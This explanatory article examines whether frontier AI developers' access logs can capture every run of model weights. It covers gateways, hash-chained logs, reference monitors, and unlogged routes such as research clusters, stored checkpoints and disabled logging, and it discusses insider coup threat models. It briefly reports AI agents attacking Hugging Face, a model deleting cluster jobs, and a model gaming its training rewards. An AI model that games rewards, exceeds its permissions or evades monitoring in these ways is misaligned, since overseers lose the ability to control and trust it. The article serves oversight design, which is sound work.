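# Unlogged use of frontier AI models: can an access log record every run of the weights?

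## How a frontier model is run and what an access log records

An access log for an AI model records who used the model, when, and how. Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, can keep such a log because ordinary use passes through a gateway, a service they operate that checks who is asking and forwards the request. The model itself is a large file of numbers. Anyone with a copy of that file, suitable hardware and the right code can run it without the gateway, and the run leaves no entry in the log. The problem of unlogged use is whether a developer can prevent such runs. Runs by the developer's own staff are the hardest to prevent, because the staff include engineers whose jobs require access to the file and executives who can tell those engineers what to do.

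### Weights and the code that runs them

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. A language model processes text through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. To set them, a training program repeatedly feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Engineers save copies, called checkpoints, during training, so a developer ends up with many stored versions of one model, including some from before the stages of training that teach it to refuse harmful requests.

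Inference is the use of the model to produce output. It reads the weights without changing them, so the weights file holds no record of how many times the model has been run. Developers rarely disclose the size of their frontier models, but one trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

The hardware is harder to get. Models of this kind run on accelerators, which are chips built to do a lot of arithmetic in parallel. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an engineering report on faults that had degraded its Claude models, the company has to split its models across tens of chips or more. It uses three makes of accelerator (Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium), and each needs its own optimizations. The serving code loads the weights onto the chips, combines the chips' partial results and picks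 the words. An outsider with a stolen weights file would also have to write or steal serving code, which an insider already has.

### One request, from the screen to the chips and back

Suppose an employee asks an internal coding assistant why a test keeps failing. The assistant, a program on her laptop, sends her question, the relevant code and her credentials to the gateway in one message. The gateway checks the credentials, determines which model she may use, and picks a pool of servers to handle the request.

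Requests can go to the wrong servers by accident. On August 5, 2025, Anthropic began misrouting some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, after a routine load-balancing change. Engineers deployed a fix on September 4. A log that recorded only each request's intended destination would have listed the wrong servers for all the misrouted requests.

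On the servers, the serving code breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs them through the weights and gets a probability for every possible next token. It draws one at random from the more likely tokens. Anthropic keeps only the top tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. The code appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is finished. The answer then goes back through the gateway to the employee's screen. Sometimes the answer is a request to use a tool, such as one to run the failing test. The assistant runs the test and sends the result to the model as a new request, so a single task can involve dozens of requests through the gateway.

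The gateway is the natural place to write the log entry, because input and output both pass through it and it has already identified who sent the request. Software on the laptop could write the entry instead, but it would miss requests sent from a homemade script. Logging inside the serving code would record requests that bypass the gateway, but only on servers where nobody has deleted the logging lines.

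AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* gives the full format of one such log, which customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to models, can keep of their own calls. Each entry has the time, the account, the caller's identity, a unique request number, the model, the input, the output, and the number of input and output tokens. These are the obvious things to record, though a developer's internal log may well look different. Bedrock fills in everything automatically except an optional set of tags, such as a team name, which the caller supplies. The caller therefore cannot simply type in a colleague's name as the identity. But the identity is a set of credentials, so if several engineers share one set, the entry will not show which of them made the call.

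Bedrock's log format has no separate field for tools. A tool call appears within the text of the input and output, and any record of what the tool then did on the employee's machine would have to come from that machine. Each entry holds at most 100 KB of input or output. Anything longer, which a long coding session could easily be, goes to separate storage with a pointer from the entry, so there are two stores to preserve. Amazon leaves this logging off by default, and a customer who turns it on can turn it off again.

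An access log can record that a certain account called a certain model at 14:05 without recording any text. Governments' contracts with AI companies often require zero data retention, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* from Forethought, a research group that studies the social effects of advanced AI. The developer may then hold no text from some of the most consequential uses of its model.

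### Why the weights do not need the gateway

The model's computation does not depend on the gateway. Without it, the same weights and serving code, given the same input, produce the same probabilities for the next token, apart from small rounding differences between types of chip. People who download openly published weights run models this way every day on their own machines, and the developer has no record of these runs.

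A gateway in front of a model lets the company bill customers, cap their usage, filter requests and keep an access log. The company adds these functions around the model, so the log records only traffic through the gateway. It has an entry for every use of the weights only if nobody can reach them by another path.

### Hashes, signatures and chained logs

Cryptography offers good tools for protecting a log once it exists. The simplest is the hash function, which computes a short string of fixed length from any file. The standard SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, which fit in 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one weight in a trillion gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a string, so a hash can be used to identify a file. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar,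 2025) recommends that developers hash a model's weights immediately after training and save the result in several safe places, so that people can check later that nobody has tampered with the model. This verifies the copy being checked but doesn't show how many other copies exist.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed a message. The private key stays secret, but it is mathematically linked to a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message, the holder hashes it and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature matches both the key and that exact message. A gateway can sign each log entry this way, and a chip can sign a statement of the software it has loaded, which is called attestation. Signatures are reliable only if the private key is protected, because an administrator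 who can use the gateway's key can sign entries for requests that never took place.

A hash-chained log links its entries so that nobody can quietly edit an old one. Each entry's hash covers the text of that entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

h(n) = H( h(n−1), entry n )

Here H is the hash function and h(n) is the hash stored with entry n. If someone alters entry 500 in a log of 10,000, h(500) changes, which changes h(501), and so on up to h(10,000). The forger can recompute all of these hashes, so the chain protects very little while one person controls it. The protection comes from regularly giving the latest hash to someone outside that person's control, who can later recompute the chain and compare. The comparison will reveal edits to anything older than the last deposit. This secures integrity, meaning that nobody can change or remove entries unnoticed. It does not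 secure completeness, because a chain of 10,000 entries verifies even if people ran the model 12,000 times.

### Logging and monitoring

Logging is only one part of monitoring, though people often use the two words interchangeably. The essay *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* divides monitoring into logging (keeping the record), analysis (examining it) and enforcement (acting on what turns up). It argues that AI companies should at minimum log all internal use of their frontier models, analyze the logs afterwards for signs of scheming (a model working against its developer while hiding that it does so), and follow up on worrying patterns. It also argues that companies will probably soon need to add real-time controls that can intervene during an interaction.

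A company can have an access log and still be slow to notice a problem. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI took a week to realize its own agents were responsible. Rules about who may read a log can also delay detection. While Anthropic's engineers were looking for the faults of August 2025, the company's privacy controls limited how and when they could look at users' conversations, and Anthropic lists this among the reasons detection was slow. Those controls protect users, and few people would want them removed, but they mean that a company can log everything while hardly anyone reads the logs.

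One reason to keep a log is to track spending. Amazon's documentation, for example, includes a ready-made query that ranks callers by the number of tokens they have used. Another reason is safety. According to the essay on unmonitored use, companies rely on unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyze the results of safety tests. If one of those models slipped a weakness into the code that confines it, investigators would first check the record of its internal use.

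### The case for logging senior insiders

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are more worried about the people in charge. In a Forethought report, they argue that a small group, perhaps a single person, could seize control of a state using AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Developers normally train a released model to refuse such requests, and they monitor what people ask it to do. Someone planning to seize power would want a model without these guardrails. Developers do make such "helpful-only" models, for example to find out what a model could do if it never refused. Senior executives are best placed to get hold of one, because they may already have the necessary permissions or be able to demand them. The report therefore concludes that security has to hold against even the most senior insiders. It suggests confining guardrail-free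 models to APIs (interfaces through which a program sends requests without touching the weights) that log and monitor use, or requiring several people's permission for access. Developers could also avoid training such models at all, though the report warns that any fine-tuning might produce one anyway.

A chief executive who can demand access can also demand that someone switch off the log. The authors accept that a power-seeking leader could remove such measures, but they argue that removal becomes harder once a measure is well established and well justified. They also argue that many people who might seize power are opportunists. A leader might start to think about it only after a superintelligent helpful-only model had pointed out that seizing power was the best route to his goals and had drafted a plan that left him plausible deniability. Restricted access could prevent that conversation.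 This seems right, but how much it helps depends on the share of opportunists, which nobody knows. A logged API alone looks weak against a person who has made up his mind and has authority over the infrastructure team. The authors acknowledge the technical part of this problem in the report's footnotes, where they say that the restriction also needs strong security around the weights, since a person who can copy them doesn't need the API.

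They also say that reviewing logs after the event helps a good deal only when the plotter needs many harmful responses from the model, because reviewers then have time to notice. In a military system, one bad response might be enough to cause a catastrophe before anyone reviewed the logs. Some misuse shows up only as a pattern over many sessions, so they want developers to record the user's role and duties alongside the activity.

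The paper acknowledges that such measures could reduce researchers' productivity and create legal risk. A court can subpoena a log as evidence, so a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to record less, even if nobody there is seeking power. The paper proposes looking for versions that interfere less with work, because developers are more likely to adopt those and to keep them under pressure. In April 2025 it judged AI too limited to help much with a coup, and it called for the safeguards to be in place before that changed.

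All of this assumes that use of the model appears in the log. After the Hugging Face attack, Kahn reports, about 10% of the logs of the agents' activity turned out to be missing because OpenAI had not preserved them. That gap is serious, but it could at least be measured. Use that never produced an entry cannot be counted from the log. Bedrock is a small, innocent example. AWS notes that its invocation logging covers calls through one endpoint, the network address that accepts requests, but does not currently capture calls to the same interfaces through another. A customer could confirm that every entry in that log was correct and still not know how many calls had gone to the other endpoint.

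## What it means for an access log to be complete

An access log is truthful if every use of the model it describes took place, and complete if it describes every use that took place. Let U be the set of real uses of the weights over some period, and L the set of uses that the log describes. The log is truthful if L ⊆ U and complete if U ⊆ L. Comparing the sizes of U and L is not enough to establish either property. If people ran a model five times and the log describes four of those runs plus an invented one, both sets have five members, but the log is neither truthful nor complete.

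An auditor can test whether a log is truthful by picking entries and looking for the run behind each one. Completeness is harder to test, because he would have to start from the runs, and he has no list of the unrecorded ones. In their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder call the prevention of all unauthorized use a negative requirement. To prove that a system meets it, a designer has to show that he has anticipated every possible threat. Completeness is also a negative requirement, because it means that no run lacks an entry.

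Integrity concerns only whether a log is consistent with its earlier versions. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, define it using the signed summaries that a log's operator publishes as the log grows. Their definition, which does not refer to U, requires that any two summaries that pass the consistency check agree on every event in their shared history.

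### A chain of five entries

A small hash chain shows the difference. Instead of a real hash function, it uses a toy one that is easy to check by hand. The function multiplies the previous chain value by 7, adds the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The entries are the token counts of five requests, the chain starts from 0, and an outside auditor holds a copy of the last value, 81.

| What someone does | Entries in the log | Chain values | Matches the auditor's 81? |
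|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12, 40, 7, 25, 31 | 12, 24, 75, 50, 81 | Yes |
| Changes the third entry to 9 | 12, 40, 9, 25, 31 | 12, 24, 77, 64, 79 | No |
| Deletes the third entry | 12, 40, 25, 31 | 12, 24, 93, 82 | No |
| Runs the weights a sixth time, with no entry | 12, 40, 7, 25, 31 | 12, 24, 75, 50, 81 | Yes |

A forger could easily find other entries that end in 81, so real logs use functions such as SHA-256. A better function would not change the bottom row, because the sixth run was never an input to the calculation.

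More elaborate schemes have the same limit. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, give the logging machine a secret key that authenticates each entry. After every entry, the machine hashes the key to get the next one and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over after the fifth entry finds only the sixth key. He cannot derive the earlier keys from it, so he cannot forge the first five entries. He can delete them, but a trusted machine that later checks the log will detect the deletion. Schneier and Kelsey say that nothing can protect entries written after the takeover, because the machine will then write whatever the intruder wants. An engineer who administers the logging machine has this control from the start.

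Crosby and Wallach designed a log that can be checked without trusting the machine that keeps it. A client that sends the machine an event gets back a signed summary and passes this on to auditors, who can demand proof that the event is still in the log. In a log of 80 million events, the design cuts the data needed for one such proof from about 800 MB to 3 KB, so overhead is no longer much of an excuse for weak integrity. Crosby and Wallach also mention insiders who may want to perform "unlogged activities". But their guarantee covers an event only after a client has correctly inserted it, and they have to trust the client to do that. In a log of model use, the client is whoever runs the model, so an insider can avoid leaving a record by not sending the event.

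### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The standard answer to this problem comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study focuses mainly on malicious users who already have legitimate access, because a barrier around the system doesn't stop them. It proposes a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

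Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because otherwise a user can disable the check. It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and open to full analysis. Finally, it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, or nobody can know that it works in every case.

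Anderson tried the conditions on a commercial system of the day, a Honeywell 635 running the operating system GCOS III. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But when a program needed to read or write a file, the operating system did it with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not serve as the checking mechanism either, because its 200,000–300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse fully, and several teams had already broken into it, so it was hardly tamper-proof. In Anderson's view, even a failed break-in would have left the system's security unknown. Likewise, a developer that hires people to get around its log and sees them fail still doesn't know whether the log can be bypassed.

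Saltzer and Schroeder call their version of "always invoked" complete mediation: the system must check every access to every object. This requirement also covers initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. For a model, those include loading the weights when a server starts, restoring them from a backup, and debugging a crashed server. During this work, engineers handle the weights directly, which customers never do.

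A log has to do less than a reference monitor, since it must record access but doesn't have to refuse it. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of relying on records alone, an approach they call compromise recording. Their example is a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get in, but the owner will see the damage. A break-in on a computer usually leaves no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo the traces. Copying a weights file, for example, leaves the original unchanged.

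### A gateway against Anderson's three conditions

Engineers can run the weights directly on the machines behind an ordinary gateway or from a stored copy, so the gateway is not always invoked. By Anderson's rule, the security apparatus includes the serving code, the storage system and any other software that can read the weights. Anderson thought a query system, which is much like a gateway, could be made secure on the machines of 1972 if users could only send queries. Customers of a model are limited in this way, but any of the people who maintain the system could plant a trap door, so he wanted all of them cleared and of the highest reliability. A gateway can therefore give a nearly complete log of customers' use but little assurance about staff.

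An access log can also be switched off. Amazon's customers can do this to their Bedrock log with a setting, and engineers who deploy a developer's internal gateway can presumably do much the same. Requiring two people to approve such changes would help. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend mechanisms that need two keys, so that no single breach of trust is enough to defeat them, and suggest that different people or organizations could hold the keys. Two employees who both report to the chief executive would protect the log from him less well than one employee and an outside body.

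Developers don't publish the size of their gateways, but a program that checks credentials, balances load, filters requests and bills customers is unlikely to be small. Size matters because, as Saltzer and Schroeder observe, users don't normally try unwanted paths, so a mistake that opens one goes unnoticed. The obvious remedy is to move logging and access to the weights into a small separate component, which is the idea behind proposals to release decryption keys only to machines that log.

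Designers must also choose whether the model keeps running when the logging system fails. If the gateway keeps answering requests, customers still get service, but log entries are lost without anyone noticing. If the system refuses to run the model until it has written the entry, a fault causes an outage, and somebody complains within minutes. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to make lack of access the default supports refusal. Refusal reduces availability somewhat, so commercial pressure favors answering requests even when they can't be logged.

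### Coverage and detection

Suppose people and programs use a developer's models 10 million times a day and the log records 99.9% of those uses, leaving 10,000 unrecorded. If the logging system drops entries at random, each use has a 0.1% chance of going unrecorded, and somebody who needs two harmful answers has a one-in-a-million chance of getting both without an entry. But if an insider knows a way around the gateway and always uses it, the log will record none of that insider's uses. Coverage is P(logged), while catching the insider depends on P(logged | misuse), which can be zero even when P(logged) is 0.999.

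His secret runs would barely change the coverage figure either. A hundred a day would lower it from 99.9% to 99.899%. Nobody could observe that change, because calculating coverage requires knowing the size of U, though statistical tests can estimate it under assumptions about how the missing uses arise. Raising coverage to 99.99% would remove 9,000 of the 10,000 daily gaps but might leave his route open, so closing a route that honest staff use five times a day could do more good.

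Anderson blamed the insecurity of commercial systems on designers who assumed that any violation would be an accident. Saltzer and Schroeder grant that controls against mistakes are useful because they make it likely that a remaining breach is deliberate, but say it would be wrong to claim that such controls provide security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, describes controls of this kind, which the company was building to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) with weaker safeguards. The company had also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use. Both steps should reduce accidents, but there is little reason to expect them to stop a determined employee.

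When the losses are accidental, the percentage is informative if they have nothing to do with who is asking or why. A log server that crashes for a minute comes close to meeting this condition, but many accidents don't. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the total at around 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people, whom outside vendors had vetted. The classifiers covered none of these exchanges, whatever share of Anthropic's total traffic they made up.

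The cause was a flag meant for internal use, which switched off the blocking and, according to The Next Web, the logging as well. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) specifies that the classifiers' warnings went unrecorded but the company retained the conversations. Anthropic could therefore scan them later with one of its models. Its staff then read 62 flagged conversations that were not part of deliberate testing, and found no misuse that gave attackers practical help. The retained conversations allowed Anthropic to partly repair the monitoring failure. After another incident, which involved bypassed permissions, Anthropic could not confirm its reading of events because there was no monitoring record to check, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog's account of the company's own report.

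### What counts as a use

A use is any computation that applies the weights, or part of them, to some input, and U is the set of all uses. A developer could instead define U as the set of requests that reach its gateway, but then a working gateway would have a complete log by definition, and the claim of completeness would not rule out unlogged runs elsewhere.

A log can be complete with one entry per request, or per job that somebody launches, if the entry also gives the size of the job. It doesn't need an entry for each forward pass, which is one trip of data through the model's layers. The whole prompt takes a single pass, and each further token of the answer takes another (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*). Logging every pass for ten million 500-token answers a day would produce about five billion entries a day, nearly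 all useless.

A complete log needs an entry for each training job, with enough detail about its code and data for a reviewer to tell what it did. Training also involves forward passes, although usually nobody reads the resulting predictions. Somebody could save those predictions and set the learning rate to zero. Since training software multiplies each adjustment to the weights by the learning rate, the weights would stay unchanged, and the job would be an inference service logged as training.

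The case for logging is clearer in reinforcement learning. The model writes answers or uses tools, a program scores the results, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Everything up to the scoring is ordinary inference, and the model may be at its least predictable during it. In 2026, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor that training. The company had to modify the classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading it. A plain log that is not used in the scoring avoids this problem, so there is little reason to leave these outputs out.

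A batch evaluation might put 10,000 questions to a model with one command. A complete log can record the batch as a single entry, as long as that entry identifies the whole set of questions and answers. Otherwise an insider could add twenty questions of his own to a routine test without the log showing it.

Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, often save activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. The run that produces the activations is a use of the model, but opening the saved file later is not, because it applies no weights. If a researcher feeds the activations into the model's last ten layers to see what it would have written, she applies part of the weights, so the log needs an entry. A rule that counted only complete runs from prompt to answer would miss this use.

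Agents make it harder to say who the user is. Suppose an employee gives an agent a task, and the agent starts twenty sub-agents that each send hundreds of requests with the employee's credentials. Even if every request has an entry, a reader couldn't distinguish what the employee asked for from what the agents did on their own. Anderson treated a program that runs on a user's behalf as an extension of that user, which is a sensible rule for assigning responsibility. But to reconstruct events, a reader also needs each entry to identify the request that led to it.

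Some logs record the user and the time but no text. Such a log can be complete in the sense of U ⊆ L and still be nearly useless to an investigator. It would show that a named engineer used a model without refusal training for three hours, but not what he asked. A middle course is to store hashes of the input and output, so that if someone later produces a transcript, an investigator can check that it is genuine. Hashes can't recover a transcript once every copy is deleted, and an outsider who sees them could guess short or predictable text and confirm the guess by hashing it.

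These cases suggest a minimum for each entry:

- a unique number, with the start and end times
- the accountable person, the program that sent the request, and the number of any entry that gave rise to it
- the machine, with hashes of the weights and of the code that ran them
- the kind of job and its size, in tokens or chip-hours
- hashes of the input and output, and the location of the full text if anyone has kept it

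The hash of the code matters because people supply the label for the kind of job and can supply a false one. Recording the random seed, the number that fixes which tokens the software draws, would also help. With the seed and the full text, an auditor can re-run a request and check whether the named model plausibly produced the answer. Rinberg and colleagues base a verification method on this, allowing for small differences between runs. The method tests whether existing entries are true. They note that attackers can also go through development environments or stolen backups, which their check of server outputs does not cover.

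A developer that says it logs "all use" of its models may not count every run of the weights as use. Which runs are missing from the log depends on the developer's definition.

| If "use" means only | A complete log can still lack |
|---|---|
| Requests that reach the gateway | Runs on any machine that people can reach another way |
| Conversations with people | Automated evaluations and the work of sub-agents |
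| Use by agents | An ordinary chat in which someone plans a crime with a model that never refuses |
| Inference outside training | Everything a model writes or does during reinforcement learning |
| Use of released models | Unreleased models and early checkpoints, including those without refusal training |
| Loading the weights onto a machine | Whatever people did during the weeks the weights stayed loaded |

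## Ways of running the weights outside the gateway

A developer loads its weights on many machines besides the ones that serve customers. Nearly all of these machines do legitimate work, and most keep some kind of record. But engineers usually set up these records for other purposes, such as sharing chips between teams or working out why a job crashed.

### Access before a model's release

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) drops the word "exclusively" because companies also do sensitive work with models they sell to the public. It counts any model that a developer uses for tasks such as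 AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure. The second definition is better for logging, but neither quite fits, because an engineer may be able to load a stored checkpoint that nobody has decided to deploy or is using for any of those tasks. A developer could therefore give a regulator an accurate list of its internal deployments that leaves out some of the places where people can run the weights.

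Stix and colleagues use "privileged access" to mean a group's capability and permission to use a system before its external release. A person may have only one of these. For example, a chief executive may have permission to use every model without knowing how to load one, and an engineer who maintains the storage system may be able to load models that she has no permission to use.

Stix and colleagues describe three sizes of group that might have access. It may be the whole company, possibly including contractors, or only chosen teams, sometimes along with government partners and outside testers. The smallest group is the leadership, or the chief executive alone, and they expect little or no meaningful oversight of what that group does. Even then, a few engineers have to keep the servers running, so they can probably run the model whether or not they are authorized to.

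AI systems can also be users, and Stix and colleagues consider it plausible that some internal models will be used only by AI systems. Agents already have some control over computing clusters. Anthropic mentions two incidents in its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview in which the model inadvertently deleted large numbers of cluster jobs. An agent that can delete jobs may well be able to start them too.

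*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that developers tell regulators roughly how many people can send a model requests through an API, how many can fine-tune it, and how many can reach the weights, including those of retired but still capable models. This division is useful for logging because a gateway can log everyone whose only access is through the API. The number who can reach the weights is a rough measure of how many people a developer has to trust not to run the model outside the gateway.

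Developers can use a model internally for months before releasing it. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before release, and Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it. They think the internal period has been getting shorter and cite GPT-5, which outside testers had for only three weeks. They concede that OpenAI may have tested it internally for longer, so this is weak evidence. The longest case in the Apollo report is Voice Engine, an OpenAI speech model finished in late 2022 and made public in early 2024.

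During these months the model has no paying customers, so the developer doesn't need to route its use through a gateway for billing. Delaney and colleagues also note that internal models often go through short-lived variants, so a log entry with only a model's name may not identify the weights that ran. A company presumably also keeps the weights of most models it has retired. In February 2026 Anthropic published a list of 19 Claude models going back to Claude 1.

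### Where the weights run and what gets recorded

A run outside the gateway may still appear in other records. A cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, typically records each job's account, machines, and start and finish times. It doesn't record what the job computed, so six hours on 64 chips look the same whether somebody was running an experiment or chatting with the model.

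A storage system can record each read of a weights file, with the account and the time. Cloud storage services commonly leave this logging off until the customer turns it on. Even with logging on, weeks of use may follow a single recorded read.

Network flow records show how many bytes one machine sent to another, but not the contents. They are good at showing large transfers, such as loading a two-terabyte weights file over the network, which moves about as much data as a billion 500-token answers at roughly two kilobytes each. Flow records can therefore show clearly that a machine loaded the weights, but they show very little about what happened next. If the file was already on the machine's own disk, they don't show the loading either.

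Developers publish little about what their clusters record, so the table below lists what each kind of system usually records by default. An individual developer may record more than this or less.

| Where the weights run | Legitimate purpose | Who can reach them | Usual record | What the record omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and reinforcement-learning clusters | Training the model and scoring its answers | Training engineers, cluster administrators, some agents | Scheduler entry, plus whatever the training code saves | Whether the job did only what its name suggests |
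| Research and interpretability clusters | Reading activations, editing weights, trying new methods | Researchers, cluster administrators | Scheduler entry; storage read if switched on | Prompts, answers, and the number of runs in a session |
| Evaluation harnesses (programs that set a model tasks and score it) | Measuring capabilities and safety, often without refusals | Evaluation staff, some outside testers | Scheduler entry and a results file | Transcripts, if the harness saves only scores; abandoned runs |
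| Internal test deployments and pre-release endpoints | Trying out a model or new serving code | Anyone from a few engineers to the whole company | Server's operating log; gateway entry only if somebody connected it | Often the text, and the individual user where people share credentials |
| Contractor and vendor environments | Rating answers, writing training examples, outside testing | Contractors, vendors' staff | Platform transcript or an entry under the vendor's account | The person behind a shared account; work on the vendor's own systems |
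| Copies hosted by cloud partners or government customers | Selling through other companies' clouds; classified work | The host's administrators and the customer's users | Host's or customer's log; the developer may see only totals, or nothing | From the developer's side, who asked what |
| Checkpoints copied to other storage | Backup, recovery, moving work between sites | Storage administrators and whoever controls the destination | Storage read and network flow, if switched on | Every later run on a machine outside the developer's systems |

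Reinforcement learning may be among the best-recorded uses of the weights at Anthropic, even though it produces so much text. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it logs every trajectory from reinforcement learning (a transcript of what the model wrote and did) and most trajectories from evaluations. The automated system that reviewed staff's everyday use did not cover either kind. Anthropic added that these logs allow later investigation as long as nobody has tampered with them. However, the logs come from planned jobs, and a job that somebody starts by hand on the same machines leaves a trajectory only if its code saves one.

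That leaves some evaluations without a log, and evaluators often work with "helpful-only" models, which never refuse. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic kept helpful-only snapshots of Mythos Preview alongside the standard model during training and used one in a trial measuring how much it helped people with virology protocols. An unlogged run of a helpful-only snapshot is a worse gap than an unlogged run of a model anyone can buy access to, even though each counts as one missing entry.

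Research clusters pose a different problem, because interpretability researchers need activations, which an ordinary text interface doesn't return, and so have good reason to ask for the weights themselves. According to the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic admitted in its August 2026 risk report that offline monitoring still missed some employees and some use on sensitive clusters. The admission concerns monitoring, so the company may still have logged this use.

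Contractors and outside testers usually work with weights that stay on the developer's servers. Anthropic asks organizations that run cyber evaluations to block all outside connections from the test environment by default, except the one to the model's API, and to keep the API keys outside that environment. The quality of the log then depends on how the developer has configured the servers that answer API requests. A log that recorded only the vendor's name would be poor, because vendors can make mistakes when vetting people. According to The Next Web, Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a malicious actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

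The log for a hosted copy may exist but belong to somebody else. In February 2026 Anthropic offered its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly. It also had a version for national security work, Claude Gov, on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Claude Gov refuses fewer requests, its users need at least a Secret clearance, and Anthropic did not monitor their use at the time. The government may well keep its own full log, but Anthropic couldn't vouch for it, and an auditor would need a security clearance to check it.

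Stored checkpoints are the hardest copies of the weights to do without, because a developer may need to return to one when training goes wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

Anthropic does restrict access to weights. Its February report describes a rule that a second employee must approve requests for access, and limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments. An approval presumably leaves a record too, but not of what the person then ran. The report also puts "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of these protections, a term that covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access to them. Many of the staff in the table's first three rows would qualify.

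Outsiders can't easily find out which of these routes a company has. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators need information about internal systems to oversee them, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose roughly how many employees have access to internal models, how senior they are, and what safeguards apply, such as logging of interactions. They accept that a regulator would find such a report hard to verify. The report would be more informative if the developer answered separately for each place where the weights run, because a company that says "we log interactions" could be logging its chat assistant but not its research cluster.

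### Three causes of a missing entry

Suppose an engineer spends three hours questioning a helpful-only model and the access log has no entry for the session. The remedy depends on how she ran the model, which can't be determined from the log.

She may have used a research cluster that nobody ever connected to the log. Nothing malfunctioned, and better alarms on the gateway would not have helped. The developer has to offer researchers a logged service that does what they need before it removes their direct access, or the research will stop too. It also needs an inventory of every place that loads the weights. Charnock and colleagues expect the main cost of reporting on internal models to come at the start, when a company builds its inventory of them. An inventory of machines and stored copies would presumably take longer. Until then, investigators can search the scheduler's records for chip-hours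 with no matching log entry.

She may instead have used a proper internal endpoint while its logging was off. Somebody may have switched the logging off, or it may have failed by accident, as the recording of warnings did on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The endpoint is already the right route, but the developer needs better control over its settings. It could require a second person to approve changes, have the servers refuse requests they can't log, and raise an alarm when the servers' count of generated tokens exceeds the log's. The alarm catches both accidents and sabotage, unless one person can alter the two counts.

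In its April report, Anthropic acknowledged that there were simple ways to disable its offline monitoring, and it withheld the details from the public version. The company judged that Mythos Preview was unlikely to use these methods without being told about them. That is a reasonable argument about the model, but it doesn't apply to the employees who built the system, so insiders need separate treatment here.

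She may instead have run a copy that the developer no longer controls. Delaney and colleagues treat theft of the weights separately from misuse inside the company because a thief can train away the model's refusals and use it without any of the developer's safeguards. The developer cannot log those runs by changing its gateway or clusters. Its last trace may be a record of a storage read or a large network transfer from months earlier, if someone had turned on those records. The useful remedies limit who can obtain a plaintext copy in the first place. A copy on a customer's classified network is also largely outside the developer's control, but the developer can make logging a condition of that contract.

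Someone with access to an unconnected cluster can also copy the weights elsewhere, outside the developer's control. This is a good reason to deal with copying first. A developer that connects a research cluster to the log a year late will still record everything that happens there afterwards, but it can't do the same for a copy that has already left.

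## What developers record of their own internal use

Much of the public evidence about what developers record of their own internal use comes from a single survey question. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers which safeguards they required for "broad internal deployments" of their frontier models. One option was logging every input and output from internal use and keeping the text for at least 30 days.

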